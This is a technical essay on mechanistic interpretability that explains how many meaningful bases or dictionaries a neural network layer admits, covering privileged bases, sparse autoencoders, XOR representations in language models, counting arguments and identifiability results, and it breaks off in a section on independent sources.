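# How many interpretable bases a neural network layer has, and how to choose among them

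## What it means to choose a basis for a layer

A neural network is a computer program made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new list. The list that a layer outputs for one input, such as a sentence or an image, is its *activation vector*, and in the simplest case each entry is the activation of one neuron. The field of mechanistic interpretability uses these numbers and the weights to try to work out what a trained network computes. The lists are hard to interpret because they can have thousands of entries, and in language models a single entry seldom stands for anything a person could name. So researchers rewrite each list as a combination of directions that do seem to mean something, perhaps one for French text and another for computer code. They have to choose which directions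 to use, because the same list can be rewritten in a great many ways.

### One vector, three descriptions

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their activations on some input are 3 and 1. The activation vector is then (3, 1), a point in a plane called the layer's *activation space*. The numbers 3 and 1 are the vector's coordinates along the two neuron axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new axes along (1, 1) and (−1, 1), each divided by √2 to keep its length 1. The coordinates of the same point become (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83 and (−3 + 1)/√2 ≈ −1.41. Either pair of axes is a *basis*, a set of linearly independent directions with one for each dimension of the space. Every activation vector has exactly one set of coordinates in a given basis. A plane has infinitely many bases, and their axes don't have to be at right angles.

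The third description keeps the neuron axes and adds the diagonal (1, 1)/√2. Three directions in a plane are not independent, so the vector no longer has a single description. It is 3 of the first axis plus 1 of the second, but also 2 of the first axis plus 1.41 of the diagonal, or 2.5, 0.5 and 0.71 of all three. A set of directions like this, whose weighted sums reproduce the activation vectors, is a *dictionary*, and it often has more directions than the space has dimensions. It needs an extra rule for picking the weights. The usual rule is *sparsity*, which means that few directions are active on any one input, but here two of the descriptions tie with two active directions each. Minimising the sum of the weights breaks the tie in favour of the description that uses the diagonal (3.41 against 4), so the choice depends on the rule as much as on the vector.

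A *decomposition* is any rule for writing activation vectors, or the network's computation, as a combination of simpler parts. Bases and dictionaries are both decompositions. A *feature* is a variable that might be meaningful, such as "the text is in French", whether or not the network uses it. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the active features add up. Most work on decomposing layers assumes something similar.

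### What behaviour leaves open

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes twice the first activation minus the second, which for (3, 1) gives 5. In the rotated axes its weights become 0.71 and −2.12, and 0.71 × 2.83 + 2.12 × 1.41 is again 5. This works for any weights and any change of basis. Let *h* be the activation vector and *W* the weight matrix of the next layer. Pick any invertible matrix *M*, that is, any matrix whose effect another matrix, *M*⁻¹, can undo. Make the first layer output *Mh* and replace *W* by *WM*⁻¹. The next layer then computes

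(*WM*⁻¹)(*Mh*) = *Wh*,

exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues put the argument in terms of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input. The old network and the new one agree on every possible input, so no amount of testing from outside can tell them apart, and yet their axes may have nothing in common. Since *M* can stretch and shear as well as rotate, behaviour does not even fix the angle between two feature directions.

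But the first layer must absorb *M* into its own weights, and it can't always do so. Many layers end with ReLU, which acts on each neuron separately, keeping positive numbers and replacing negative ones with zero. For example, ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the coordinates become (1.41, −2.83). ReLU then replaces the second with zero, and rotating the axes back gives (1, 1) instead of (3, 0). The rotation has changed the computation, and no matrix applied afterwards can undo this change for all inputs.

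Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices applied before a given nonlinear function have the same effect as some invertible matrix applied after it. With no nonlinearity, every invertible matrix qualifies. With ReLU, only reorderings of the neurons combined with positive rescalings qualify, and these leave the set of axes unchanged. They also tested this on a small image classifier by transforming one layer just before its ReLU, freezing the network up to that point and retraining the rest. Accuracy fell significantly less after a random reordering and rescaling than after a random rotation.

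A *privileged basis* is one that the architecture or the training treats differently from its rotations, as ReLU does with the neuron axes. Elhage and colleagues state explicitly that features need not align with a privileged basis. Its existence only makes it sensible to ask whether they do.

### The residual stream

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, contain neurons of this kind, but they also have a residual stream, whose basis can be chosen freely. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the running sum of the original word embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another. The nonlinear functions are inside the layers, so adjusting the reading matrix can cancel any rotation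 of the stream before the numbers reach those functions.

In real transformers, one can use not quite any invertible matrix, because a normalisation step comes between the stream and each layer. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length, which a rotation preserves but a stretch does not. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT* that any rotation or reflection of the stream leaves such a transformer's output unchanged, provided one multiplies it into every matrix that writes to the stream and its inverse into every matrix that reads from it. (An older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so one must first fold that step into the neighbouring weights.) They used this result to compress models by rotating the stream onto the directions in which its activations vary most and deleting the other directions. This removed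 up to 25% of the parameters of the language model Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on test tasks.

Training can privilege a basis even when the architecture does not. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a trained model and saw almost no change in its loss, as the theory predicts. But in a model of the same size, with 1,280 stream dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that reached extreme values. If features lay along random directions, extreme values would have been spread over all the coordinates. They suspected that the cause was Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate. A later post, *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this with the finding that models trained with plain gradient descent showed no privileged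 basis in the stream. I would not read much meaning into the outliers themselves, since an axis can have extreme values without representing anything.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, can arise in more than one way.

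The axes may not line up with the features. In a two-dimensional space, for example, "French" might lie along one diagonal and "computer code" along the other. Either feature then changes both coordinates, so each axis appears to mix the two. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis, which is possible because there are as many dimensions as features.

*Superposition* is the representation of more features than dimensions by overlapping directions. It is harder to deal with because a basis has only as many axes as there are dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis. Suppose three features have directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one is active with strength 1, measuring the activation vector along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. When two are active with strength 1, the readings are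 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. When all three are equally active, they cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, a model with five features and two dimensions stored only the two most important features when all of them were often active, and stored more once they became rare.

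The kind of tool that can help with a given layer depends on which of these explanations holds. In *Decomposing Activations into Features*, Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023) sort existing methods accordingly, with classical techniques such as principal component analysis for layers that have at most as many features as dimensions, and sparse dictionaries for layers that have more.

Some polysemantic neurons fit neither explanation. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly and guesses among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron,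 even though the model contains no cleaner direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for the case of many features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active elements of a large dictionary. Each learned element, with its direction and its activation, is a *latent*. An encoder turns the activation vector *x* into latent activations *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, using a weight matrix and a ReLU, so none of them is negative. A decoder then forms the reconstruction

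*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant vector and each *d* is a latent's direction, of length 1. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training lowers the average over many inputs of

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. This term alone does very little to determine the directions because, as Hänni and colleagues note, almost any choice of as many directions as there are dimensions can reconstruct any vector. The second term, the L1 penalty, is the total latent activation multiplied by λ. It breaks the tie, as in the two-neuron example, by pushing most latents to zero on any given input. Researchers usually report the resulting sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active at once. The directions must keep length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening them and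 shrinking the activations to match.

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. The researcher chooses both the dictionary size and λ, and in a real model there is no known right answer to check those choices against. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes that an SAE's output reflects the assumptions built into the tool as well as the network under study. Researchers can at least measure whether repeated runs find the same latents.

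### Variables in a program nobody wrote

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, a June 2022 note by Olah, makes the classic case for caring about the choice of basis. It compares a trained network to a compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the source code and its helpful names. The network's weights correspond to the instructions, its activations to the computer's memory, and its neurons or feature directions to the variables in that memory. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to work out which parts of memory form a variable and what each variable stands for. A line such as y = x + 5 is no help to a reader who does not know what x and y are, and a weight likewise only makes sense to someone who understands the activations it connects. Olah concludes that finding the interpretable units is "arguably" the central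 task of the field.

His analogy also covers privileged bases. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information in one byte. Similarly, activation functions operate on single neurons, which encourages features to align with individual neurons.

The search for a compiled program's variables has a right answer in principle, because a programmer usually chose them. Nobody chose the variables of a trained network, which weakens the comparison. Olah says he has no satisfactory definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car", and he wants a definition that excludes such mixtures. Bricken and colleagues ask whether models are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They take no side, though they think their evidence leans towards the former.

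### Understood, supported or used

The "right" decomposition of a layer could mean the one a person can understand, the one the activation data support, or the one the network uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, gives an example in which the last two differ. A layer represents four objects: a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. Later layers read the colour and the shape separately. An SAE with four latents trained on this layer could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", with two latents active on each input, or it could learn one latent per object, with one active. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate attributes and 1.41 for the whole objects. The data and a preference for sparsity therefore support a decomposition into objects, even though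 the network uses colour and shape separately.

A *variable the network uses* is a quantity that computation in later parts of the network depends on, and activation data alone may not reveal it. In another of the post's examples, ten ReLU neurons together approximate the square of a number. Only one direction in their ten-dimensional space affects the output. The weights after the neurons determine which direction that is, and a method based only on activations does not use those weights.

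Something similar shows up in full-sized models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which directions of the residual stream to delete. The earlier method keeps the directions with the most activation energy, or average squared activation. The new method also estimates how strongly the output responds to each direction. On Llama 3.2 3B at the 30% compression setting, the KL divergence between the pruned model's predictions and the original's was 1.58 with the earlier method and 0.94 with the new one (identical predictions would give zero). A direction's activation energy is evidently an imperfect guide to how much the rest of the network depends on it. This is consistent with the freedom to rotate the residual stream, because a rotation relabels the important directions without making them less important.

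Human understanding is the loosest test for choosing a basis. People can understand both a description by colour and shape and a description by whole objects, so intelligibility gives no reason to prefer either. As the number of independent attributes increases beyond two, the number of intelligible descriptions can grow exponentially.

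## Counting arguments: why the number of meaningful decompositions can be exponential

In a layer without a privileged basis, infinitely many changes of basis leave the network's behaviour the same. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a converse for the last layer, where a single matrix turns the activation vector into output scores. Suppose two networks with last layers of the same size give identical scores on every input. If the activation vectors span the whole space and neither score matrix sends a nonzero vector to zero, exactly one invertible matrix turns the first network's activation vectors into the second's. So the only choice that behaviour leaves open is which invertible matrix to apply to the activation vectors, and any of them will do.

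The claim that a layer has exponentially many interpretable bases must therefore concern a smaller set, the decompositions whose parts mean something to a person. The number of these decompositions grows exponentially if each added unit multiplies it by at least some fixed factor above 1. An argument for exponential growth needs a definition of the unit and a test for meaning, and the four arguments below differ on both.

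### Independent blocks

Suppose a layer's activation space splits into *m* blocks, each with its own dimensions, and any state of one block can occur with any state of the others. If each block has *r* meaningful descriptions, and we can choose one for each block independently, the layer has *r*^*m* descriptions.

Red and blue squares and circles can serve as a block. Write colour as 1 for red and −1 for blue, and shape as 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Then add a third axis for the product of the two:

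| Object | Colour | Shape | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue square | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Red circle | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Any two objects differ in exactly two coordinates, so the four points are all equally far apart and form a regular tetrahedron. Such shapes may not be rare. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on how mutually exclusive categories in language models form polytopes, the higher-dimensional versions of polygons.

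The three attributes play the same role in the table, even though the product was defined from the other two. Shape equals colour times product, and colour equals shape times product, so any two attributes fix the third. Swapping the shape and product axes exchanges the blue square with the blue circle and leaves the red objects where they are. If the four objects are equally common, the swap does not change the set of activation vectors, so we cannot tell from the vectors which attribute is the derived one.

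A person can therefore describe the block by colour and shape, by colour and product, or by shape and product. A dictionary with one direction per object, pointing at the corners, also works, and a sparsity penalty tends to favour it. With 4 descriptions per block, ten blocks have 4^10 = 1,048,576 descriptions in only 30 dimensions. A layer of *D* dimensions made up entirely of such blocks would have 4^(*D*/3) descriptions, or about 1.59^*D*.

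Four descriptions per block is a high count, because all three pairs of attributes use the same three axes and differ only in which two attributes count as basic. Someone who doesn't find the product meaningful is left with colour and shape or the four objects, which gives 2 descriptions per block and 2^10 = 1,024 for ten blocks. Someone who accepts the product but counts only distinct sets of directions gets the same number. Either way, the total grows exponentially as long as the number of ambiguous blocks grows with the layer. If only three of the ten blocks had alternative descriptions, with four descriptions each, the total would be 4^3 = 64.

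Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, treats the attributes and the whole objects as different representations rather than two descriptions of one thing. He also uses coloured shapes, borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on codes in neuroscience. In one code each neuron stands for one coloured shape, and in another each neuron stands for a single colour or a single shape. A *linear probe*, a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect some property, can find "red" in the first code by adding up the neurons for red things, but Olah thinks that this code should not be understood as having a "red" feature.

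This seems right where the neuron axes are privileged. But four neurons that each respond to one object also place the four objects at equal distances from each other, forming the same tetrahedron as in the table, apart from a rotation, a shift and a rescaling. If the layer's axes are arbitrary, the activation vectors alone are not enough to determine which code the network has, so Olah's distinction has to rest on something else, such as how later layers use the activations.

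### A pool of meaningful directions

The next argument does without blocks. Suppose researchers have collected *N* meaningful directions in a space of *d* dimensions. Any *d* of them that are linearly independent form a basis, so there are up to

C(*N*, *d*) = *N*! / (*d*! (*N* − *d*)!)

bases. Twenty directions in ten dimensions allow up to C(20, 10) = 184,756. If the pool always has twice as many directions as the space has dimensions, the number is close to 4^*d*/√(π*d*), so it nearly quadruples with each added dimension. A pool with just one direction to spare gives far less: eleven directions in ten dimensions allow 11 bases. Exponential growth requires the surplus to keep pace with the dimensions.

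The maximum also requires every set of *d* directions to be linearly independent. Suppose the twenty directions lie in five separate planes, four to a plane. A basis then needs two directions from each plane, and there are C(4, 2) = 6 ways to pick each pair, so there are 6^5 = 7,776 bases. This is the block argument again, with five blocks and six descriptions of each.

A more serious difficulty is that a meaningful direction doesn't guarantee a meaningful coordinate. In the earlier two-neuron example, the vector's coordinate along the first axis fell from 3 to 2 when the diagonal replaced the second axis. If the first axis is the direction for French text, the measured amount of French depends on the choice of the other axis. A coordinate is independent of the other axes only if its own axis is perpendicular to all of them, and twenty directions in ten dimensions cannot all be perpendicular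 to one another.

One way to avoid this problem is to collect linear probes instead of directions. A probe for French gives the same reading whatever other probes are used with it, so any ten independent probes in ten dimensions give ten meaningful coordinates. A pool of twenty probes again allows up to 184,756 choices of ten. But each coordinate's direction now depends on which other nine probes are chosen. The pool argument is therefore plausible if you want either meaningful directions or meaningful coordinates, but much weaker if you want both.

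### Bits and their parities

The tetrahedron's three pairs of attributes are the smallest case of a larger family. A bit is a yes-or-no variable, and the parity of several bits is true when an odd number of them are true. The parity of two bits is also called their XOR ("exclusive or"). The product attribute in the table is the parity of colour and shape, up to a change of sign. In general, *n* bits have 2^*n* − 1 parities, including the bits themselves.

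Suppose all these parities are meaningful. A generating set is a choice of *n* parities from which XORs can recover every bit. For the first member there are 2^*n* − 1 options. The second can be anything except the first, which leaves 2^*n* − 2. The third cannot be either of these or their XOR, which leaves 2^*n* − 4, and the number of excluded options keeps doubling. The product of these numbers is the size of GL(*n*, 2), the group of invertible *n* × *n* matrices of zeros and ones under arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Since the order of the members doesn't matter, the number of generating sets is

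|GL(*n*, 2)| / *n*! = (2^*n* − 1)(2^*n* − 2)(2^*n* − 4) … (2^*n* − 2^(*n*−1)) / *n*!.

For two bits this gives 3 × 2 / 2 = 3, the three pairs of attributes. If the objects also vary in size, there are three bits and 7 × 6 × 4 / 6 = 28 generating sets. The seven parities form 35 triples, and 7 of these fail because the third member is the XOR of the other two, which leaves 28. Four bits have 840 generating sets, and five have 83,328.

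Each of the 28 generating sets for the seven parities of three bits gives a different account of which three variables are basic and which four the network derives from them. Activation vectors add by ordinary arithmetic, under which no parity is a weighted sum of the others, so a layer that represents all seven parities linearly needs seven axes for them. All 28 generating sets share those axes, so choosing among them does not choose a vector-space basis.

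The number of generating sets grows faster than exponentially in the number of bits, but the number of dimensions required also grows exponentially. For a single family of parities, the number of generating sets grows more slowly than exponentially in the width of the layer. Five bits have 83,328 generating sets and need 31 dimensions, while ten tetrahedra have about a million descriptions and need only 30.

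### Whether language models represent XORs

The product attribute needs its own axis because without one, the four objects lie at the corners of a flat square, and no straight line separates the red square and the blue circle from the other two. A probe could still detect the product by multiplying the colour coordinate by the shape coordinate. Lee and Kondor consider families of probes with finitely many parameters that enter linearly, and prove that the only such families preserved by every invertible affine change of coordinates are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. In the flat square, colour and shape have degree 1 and their product has degree 2 in every basis. This is a good reason to call the product derived, but it doesn't apply to the tetrahedron, where all three attributes have degree 1.

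So it matters whether real models have the extra axis. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that language models which linearly represent two features tend to represent their XOR as well, even when it has no obvious use. Marks (2024) tried to disprove this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. He took 3,000 statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. He then fitted linear probes to the residual stream of Llama-2-13B, a 2023 language model, at the full stop that ends the statement. A probe detected almost perfectly whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains *not*" was true. A probe that detected whether at least one was true would have been only 75% accurate, because it would be wrong whenever both were true.

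The result does not follow from high dimensions alone. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read the two separate features, but their XOR no longer beat 75%. (Some accuracies on the shuffled network fell below 50%, which the discussion traced to a dependence between training and test statements, and Marks then reran the probes on a new set of 10,000 inputs.)

The city statements also contain a natural parity. A statement is true if it names the right country or contains "not", but not both. "Names the right country", "contains *not*" and "is true" are each meaningful, and any two of them determine the third. For a block like this, counting 4 descriptions seems fairer than counting 2.

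Other attempts gave weaker results. One reader tried a similar test on a different model, using product reviews instead of city statements. Probes exceeded 90% on the separate features but reached at most 75% on the XOR, though the reader had little confidence in these numbers. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another reader found accuracy above 75% only in the last layer at one stage of training. Lee and Kondor tested probes on agreement between tokens, the word pieces that a language model processes. In several sizes of Pythia, probes that multiply two linear readings scored 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points higher than linear ones on AUROC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes, so linear probes evidently miss some combinations.

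XORs may be a side effect of other computations. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a toy network with a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to compute the AND of every pair of 100 on-off inputs, three of which were active at a time. Each neuron's input weights took roughly two values, one positive and one negative, so any given pair of inputs divides the neurons into four classes. If we ignore the other 98 inputs, the activations of each class are approximately as follows.

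| Active inputs | A: both weights positive | B1: only first positive | B2: only second positive | C: both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A − B1 − B2 + C) computes AND, since it equals 1 when both inputs are active and 0 otherwise. The same neurons also give XOR, as (20/3)(B1 + B2 − 2C), although XOR was not a training target. The largest weight in the XOR formula is about 13, whereas reading a single input takes weights of at most 4.

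This difference in weights bears on a puzzle that Marks raised. Suppose a probe learns to detect feature *a* from examples in which feature *b* is always false. On those examples *a* and "*a* XOR *b*" are identical, so the probe could learn an equal mixture of the two. When *b* is true they are opposites, so the probe should fall to chance. Real probes often do better. In Marks's own data, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked on Bob's, though transfer from statements without "not" to statements with it was much poorer. If XORs require larger weights, as Newgas argues, then the usual penalties on large weights favour the plain feature. This explanation fits the activations of Llama-2-13B, where the two plain features were visible among the three directions of greatest variation and their XOR only from the sixth onwards. The real tetrahedron is therefore squashed along the XOR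 direction, and the activations give some hint about which attributes are basic.

One reply to Marks uses a theorem by Forster to prove that linear probes can read every parity of *n* bits only if the layer has at least 2^(*n*/2) dimensions. Llama-2-13B's residual stream has 5,120 dimensions, so linear probes cannot read every parity from it when *n* is more than 24. Shah expects XORs to become weaker as they involve more features, so that models represent many pairwise XORs but few of higher order.

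Suppose only the *n* bits and their pairwise XORs are meaningful. We can represent them as lines between *n* + 1 dots, one for each bit and one extra. A line from the extra dot to a bit's dot represents that bit, and a line between two bits' dots represents their XOR. A generating set is then a set of *n* lines that connects all the dots without forming a loop. Cayley's formula for counting trees gives (*n* + 1)^(*n*−1) such sets.

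| Bits | Parities | Generating sets from all parities | Generating sets from bits and pairwise XORs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| 4 | 15 | 840 | 125 |
| 5 | 31 | 83,328 | 1,296 |

Even with this restriction, the number of decompositions grows faster than exponentially in the number of bits. Results from Llama-2-13B make the premise credible for some prominent pairs of features, but the mixed replications don't support it for arbitrary pairs.

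### Levels of detail

People can also describe the same thing more or less finely. Suppose "animal" divides into "mammal" and "bird", "mammal" into "dog" and "cat", and "bird" into "robin" and "owl". A cut through this tree is a set of concepts that covers every animal exactly once. There are five:

- animal
- mammal, bird
- dog, cat, bird
- mammal, robin, owl
- dog, cat, robin, owl

Let *c*(*h*) be the number of cuts through a binary tree with *h* levels of division. One can stop at the top, which gives a single cut, or divide the top concept and cut each half separately, which gives *c*(*h* − 1) × *c*(*h* − 1) cuts. Hence

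*c*(*h*) = *c*(*h* − 1)² + 1, with *c*(0) = 1.

Trees with one to four levels have 2, 5, 26 and 677 cuts, respectively. A tree with four levels has 16 narrowest concepts, and in general the number of cuts is roughly 1.5 raised to the number of narrowest concepts.

Most of these cuts mix levels, as "dog, cat, bird" does. If all the categories in a cut must come from the same level, a four-level tree has 5 cuts instead of 677, and the number of cuts no longer grows exponentially. But mixing levels is often sensible. For example, a vet needs to tell dogs from cats but may not need to tell one kind of bird from another.

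The cuts also differ in accuracy. If the activation vectors for dogs and cats differ, a dictionary that stops at "mammal" cannot reproduce the difference. The tree therefore gives exponentially many meaningful descriptions only if we accept different amounts of error, whereas the four descriptions of a tetrahedron are all exact. Sparse autoencoders of different sizes tend to split concepts to different degrees, so the choice of level comes up in practice.

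### How many directions fit in a layer

High-dimensional spaces have another exponential property that is easy to confuse with these counts. AISafety.info, an online guide to AI safety, gives the usual estimate that *n* neurons have room for roughly exp(*Cn*) features, where *C* depends on how much the features may overlap. It derives this from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about fitting many points into few dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them.

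A short calculation gives a similar result. Suppose we draw *N* random directions, each a unit vector in *n* dimensions. The dot product of any two measures their overlap, and its absolute value exceeds ε with probability at most 2 exp(−*n*ε²/2). There are fewer than *N*²/2 pairs, so if *N* is at most exp(*n*ε²/4), the expected number of pairs with too much overlap is below 1, and at least one choice of directions has no such pair. For 5,120 dimensions and an overlap of at most 0.1, this guarantees about 360,000 directions. For 512 dimensions it guarantees only 3, which is useless because the axes already provide 512 with no overlap.

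This number measures how many features one dictionary can hold, whereas a count of decompositions measures how many different dictionaries or accounts fit the same activation vectors. A layer could hold 360,000 features and have only one meaningful decomposition, while ten tetrahedra hold a few dozen features and have a million meaningful decompositions. The nearly perpendicular directions also aren't automatically meaningful, because the calculation picks them at random.

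*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes seven quantities called capacity and stresses that the number of usable features depends on how one reads them back. In theoretical models, a single linear map that recovers every combination of active features needs a width that grows almost as the square of the number active at once. Sparse optimisation, which searches for the fewest features that explain the vector, needs a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. Computing with features requires more neurons than storing them, and AISafety.info cautions that networks may not reach the exponential estimate in practice.

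The two exponentials also depend on opposite conditions. The block argument relies on blocks that combine freely, while an exponentially large dictionary is useful only when few of its features occur together. Olah points out that *m* bits have 2^*m* states, which a network can use in two ways. If features combine freely, *n* of them need 2^*n* states, so *m* bits can store only *m* features. If no two features ever occur together, *m* bits can store about 2^*m* of them, though reading them back takes a nonlinear step. He calls the first strategy composition and the second superposition, and notes that a network can mix the two when features combine only rarely.

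### Meaningful parts and a meaningful whole

Counting a million descriptions for ten tetrahedra assumes that a description is meaningful as a whole if it is meaningful in each block. Suppose the blocks stand for ten positions in a picture, with one coloured shape in each. One of the descriptions uses colour and shape at position 1, whole objects at position 2, shape and product at position 3, and so on. A person can read every part of it, but to find out whether the picture contains anything red, they would have to follow a different procedure at each position. Few people would call this a single interpretation of the layer. If every position must use the same kind of description, only 4 descriptions remain, however many positions there are.

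The premise is more reasonable when blocks concern unrelated things. People describe playing cards by suit and rank and dogs by breed without confusion. If the blocks fall into *g* kinds, and blocks of the same kind must be described the same way, there are 4^*g* descriptions. The number then grows exponentially with the number of kinds, which may be much smaller than the number of blocks.

Dependence between blocks reduces the number further. Suppose all ten objects in a picture always have the same colour. A description that leaves the shared colour implicit misses the most obvious fact about the layer, so it seems fair to require every block to list colour. Each block can then pair colour with either shape or product, and the total falls from 1,048,576 to 2^10 = 1,024. If the product isn't meaningful, every block must use colour and shape, and the layer has only one description.

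The number of descriptions can still grow exponentially when the dependence is milder. Suppose the network compares the colours of neighbouring objects, and set the product aside, so that each position can be described either by colour and shape or by whole objects. If both neighbours use whole objects, a rule for "same colour" has to cover 16 pairs of objects. If only one does, the rule has to cover 8 combinations of an object and a colour. A limit that allows 8 cases but not 16 excludes only the descriptions in which two neighbours both use whole objects. Of the 1,024 descriptions of ten positions, 144 survive, and each further position still multiplies the number by about 1.62. Local constraints like this one slow the exponential growth, while a constraint that links all the blocks can end it. Under some conditions, assumptions about how the features are distributed leave only one decomposition.

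## Uniqueness theorems: when activation data determine one decomposition

A decomposition is *identifiable* if the data and some stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling its parts. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate this with coins. A biased coin's probability of heads can be estimated from many tosses. But suppose a computer draws a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability as a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish them.

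Activation vectors correspond to the tosses, and features to the hidden μ and σ. Whether the vectors determine the features depends on our assumptions about the features, so we start with almost none and add them one at a time.

### Arbitrary coordinates

Wentworth (2022), in *Coordinate-Free Interpretability Theory*, asks what structure in a network survives any smooth, reversible change of coordinates at each layer, including changes to curved coordinates such as polar ones. Near any one input, the Jacobian, a matrix of slopes, approximates what a layer does. Changing coordinates multiplies this matrix on both sides by invertible matrices, which we can choose to turn it into any other matrix of the same size and rank. The rank is the number of independent directions that get through the layer. If a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs passes everything through a summary of 22 numbers,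 the rank is at most 22 in every coordinate system.

Coordinate changes also preserve topological properties of a function that involve more than a single input. In Wentworth's discrete version, relabelling can't turn a function that sends three of five inputs to one value and two to another into one that sends four to one value and one to the other. For smooth functions, the corresponding property is the shape of the set of inputs that share an output, such as whether it forms one loop or two.

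Finding sparse connections between layers gives no information if all coordinates are allowed, because suitable coordinates turn any Jacobian of rank 22 into a matrix with 22 ones and zeros everywhere else, whatever the network computes. Wentworth takes this as a reason to restrict the coordinates, since he expects sparsity to play a big role in a working theory. The restriction might come from the data, the distribution of the initial weights or the training process. He also guesses that low-dimensional summaries would unlock a bit less than half of interpretability.

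It might also come from the architecture. A reader of Wentworth's post suggests allowing only changes that keep the layers in the form of a neural network, and cites results showing that a ReLU network's behaviour then determines its weights, up to reordering and rescaling the neurons. The exceptions have measure zero, so randomly chosen weights would almost never be among them, but training may push networks towards them. Suppose two neurons have identical input weights, and their output weights are 2 and 3. Changing the output weights to 1 and 4 leaves the network's behaviour the same. Such a network could compute the same function with fewer neurons, and trained networks are often easy to prune. Even when a network's behaviour does determine its weights, this establishes only what each neuron computes, not which features the layer represents.

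### Independent sources

Suppose next that each activation vector is a linear mixture *x* = *As*, where the entries of *s* are statistically independent hidden variables called sources. There are as many sources as dimensions, and the mixing matrix *A* is invertible. Without loss of generality, each source has mean 0 and variance 1.

If the sources are Gaussian (normally distributed), their joint density is

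*p*(*s*) = (2π)^(−*n*/2) exp(−‖*s*‖²/2),

which depends only on the length of *s*. Let *U* be any rotation, and let *t* = *Us*. Rotations preserve length and volume, so *t* has the same density as *s*, and its entries are again independent. Since *x* = *As* = (*AU*ᵀ)*t*, the mixing matrices *A* and *AU*ᵀ produce the same distribution of activation vectors, and the data cannot tell them apart.

The data determine the covariance matrix *AA*ᵀ, which determines *A* up to a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This is because *B*⁻¹*A* must be orthogonal if *AA*ᵀ = *BB*ᵀ. In 512 dimensions, the covariance matrix has 131,328 independent entries, about half of the 262,144 entries in *A*.

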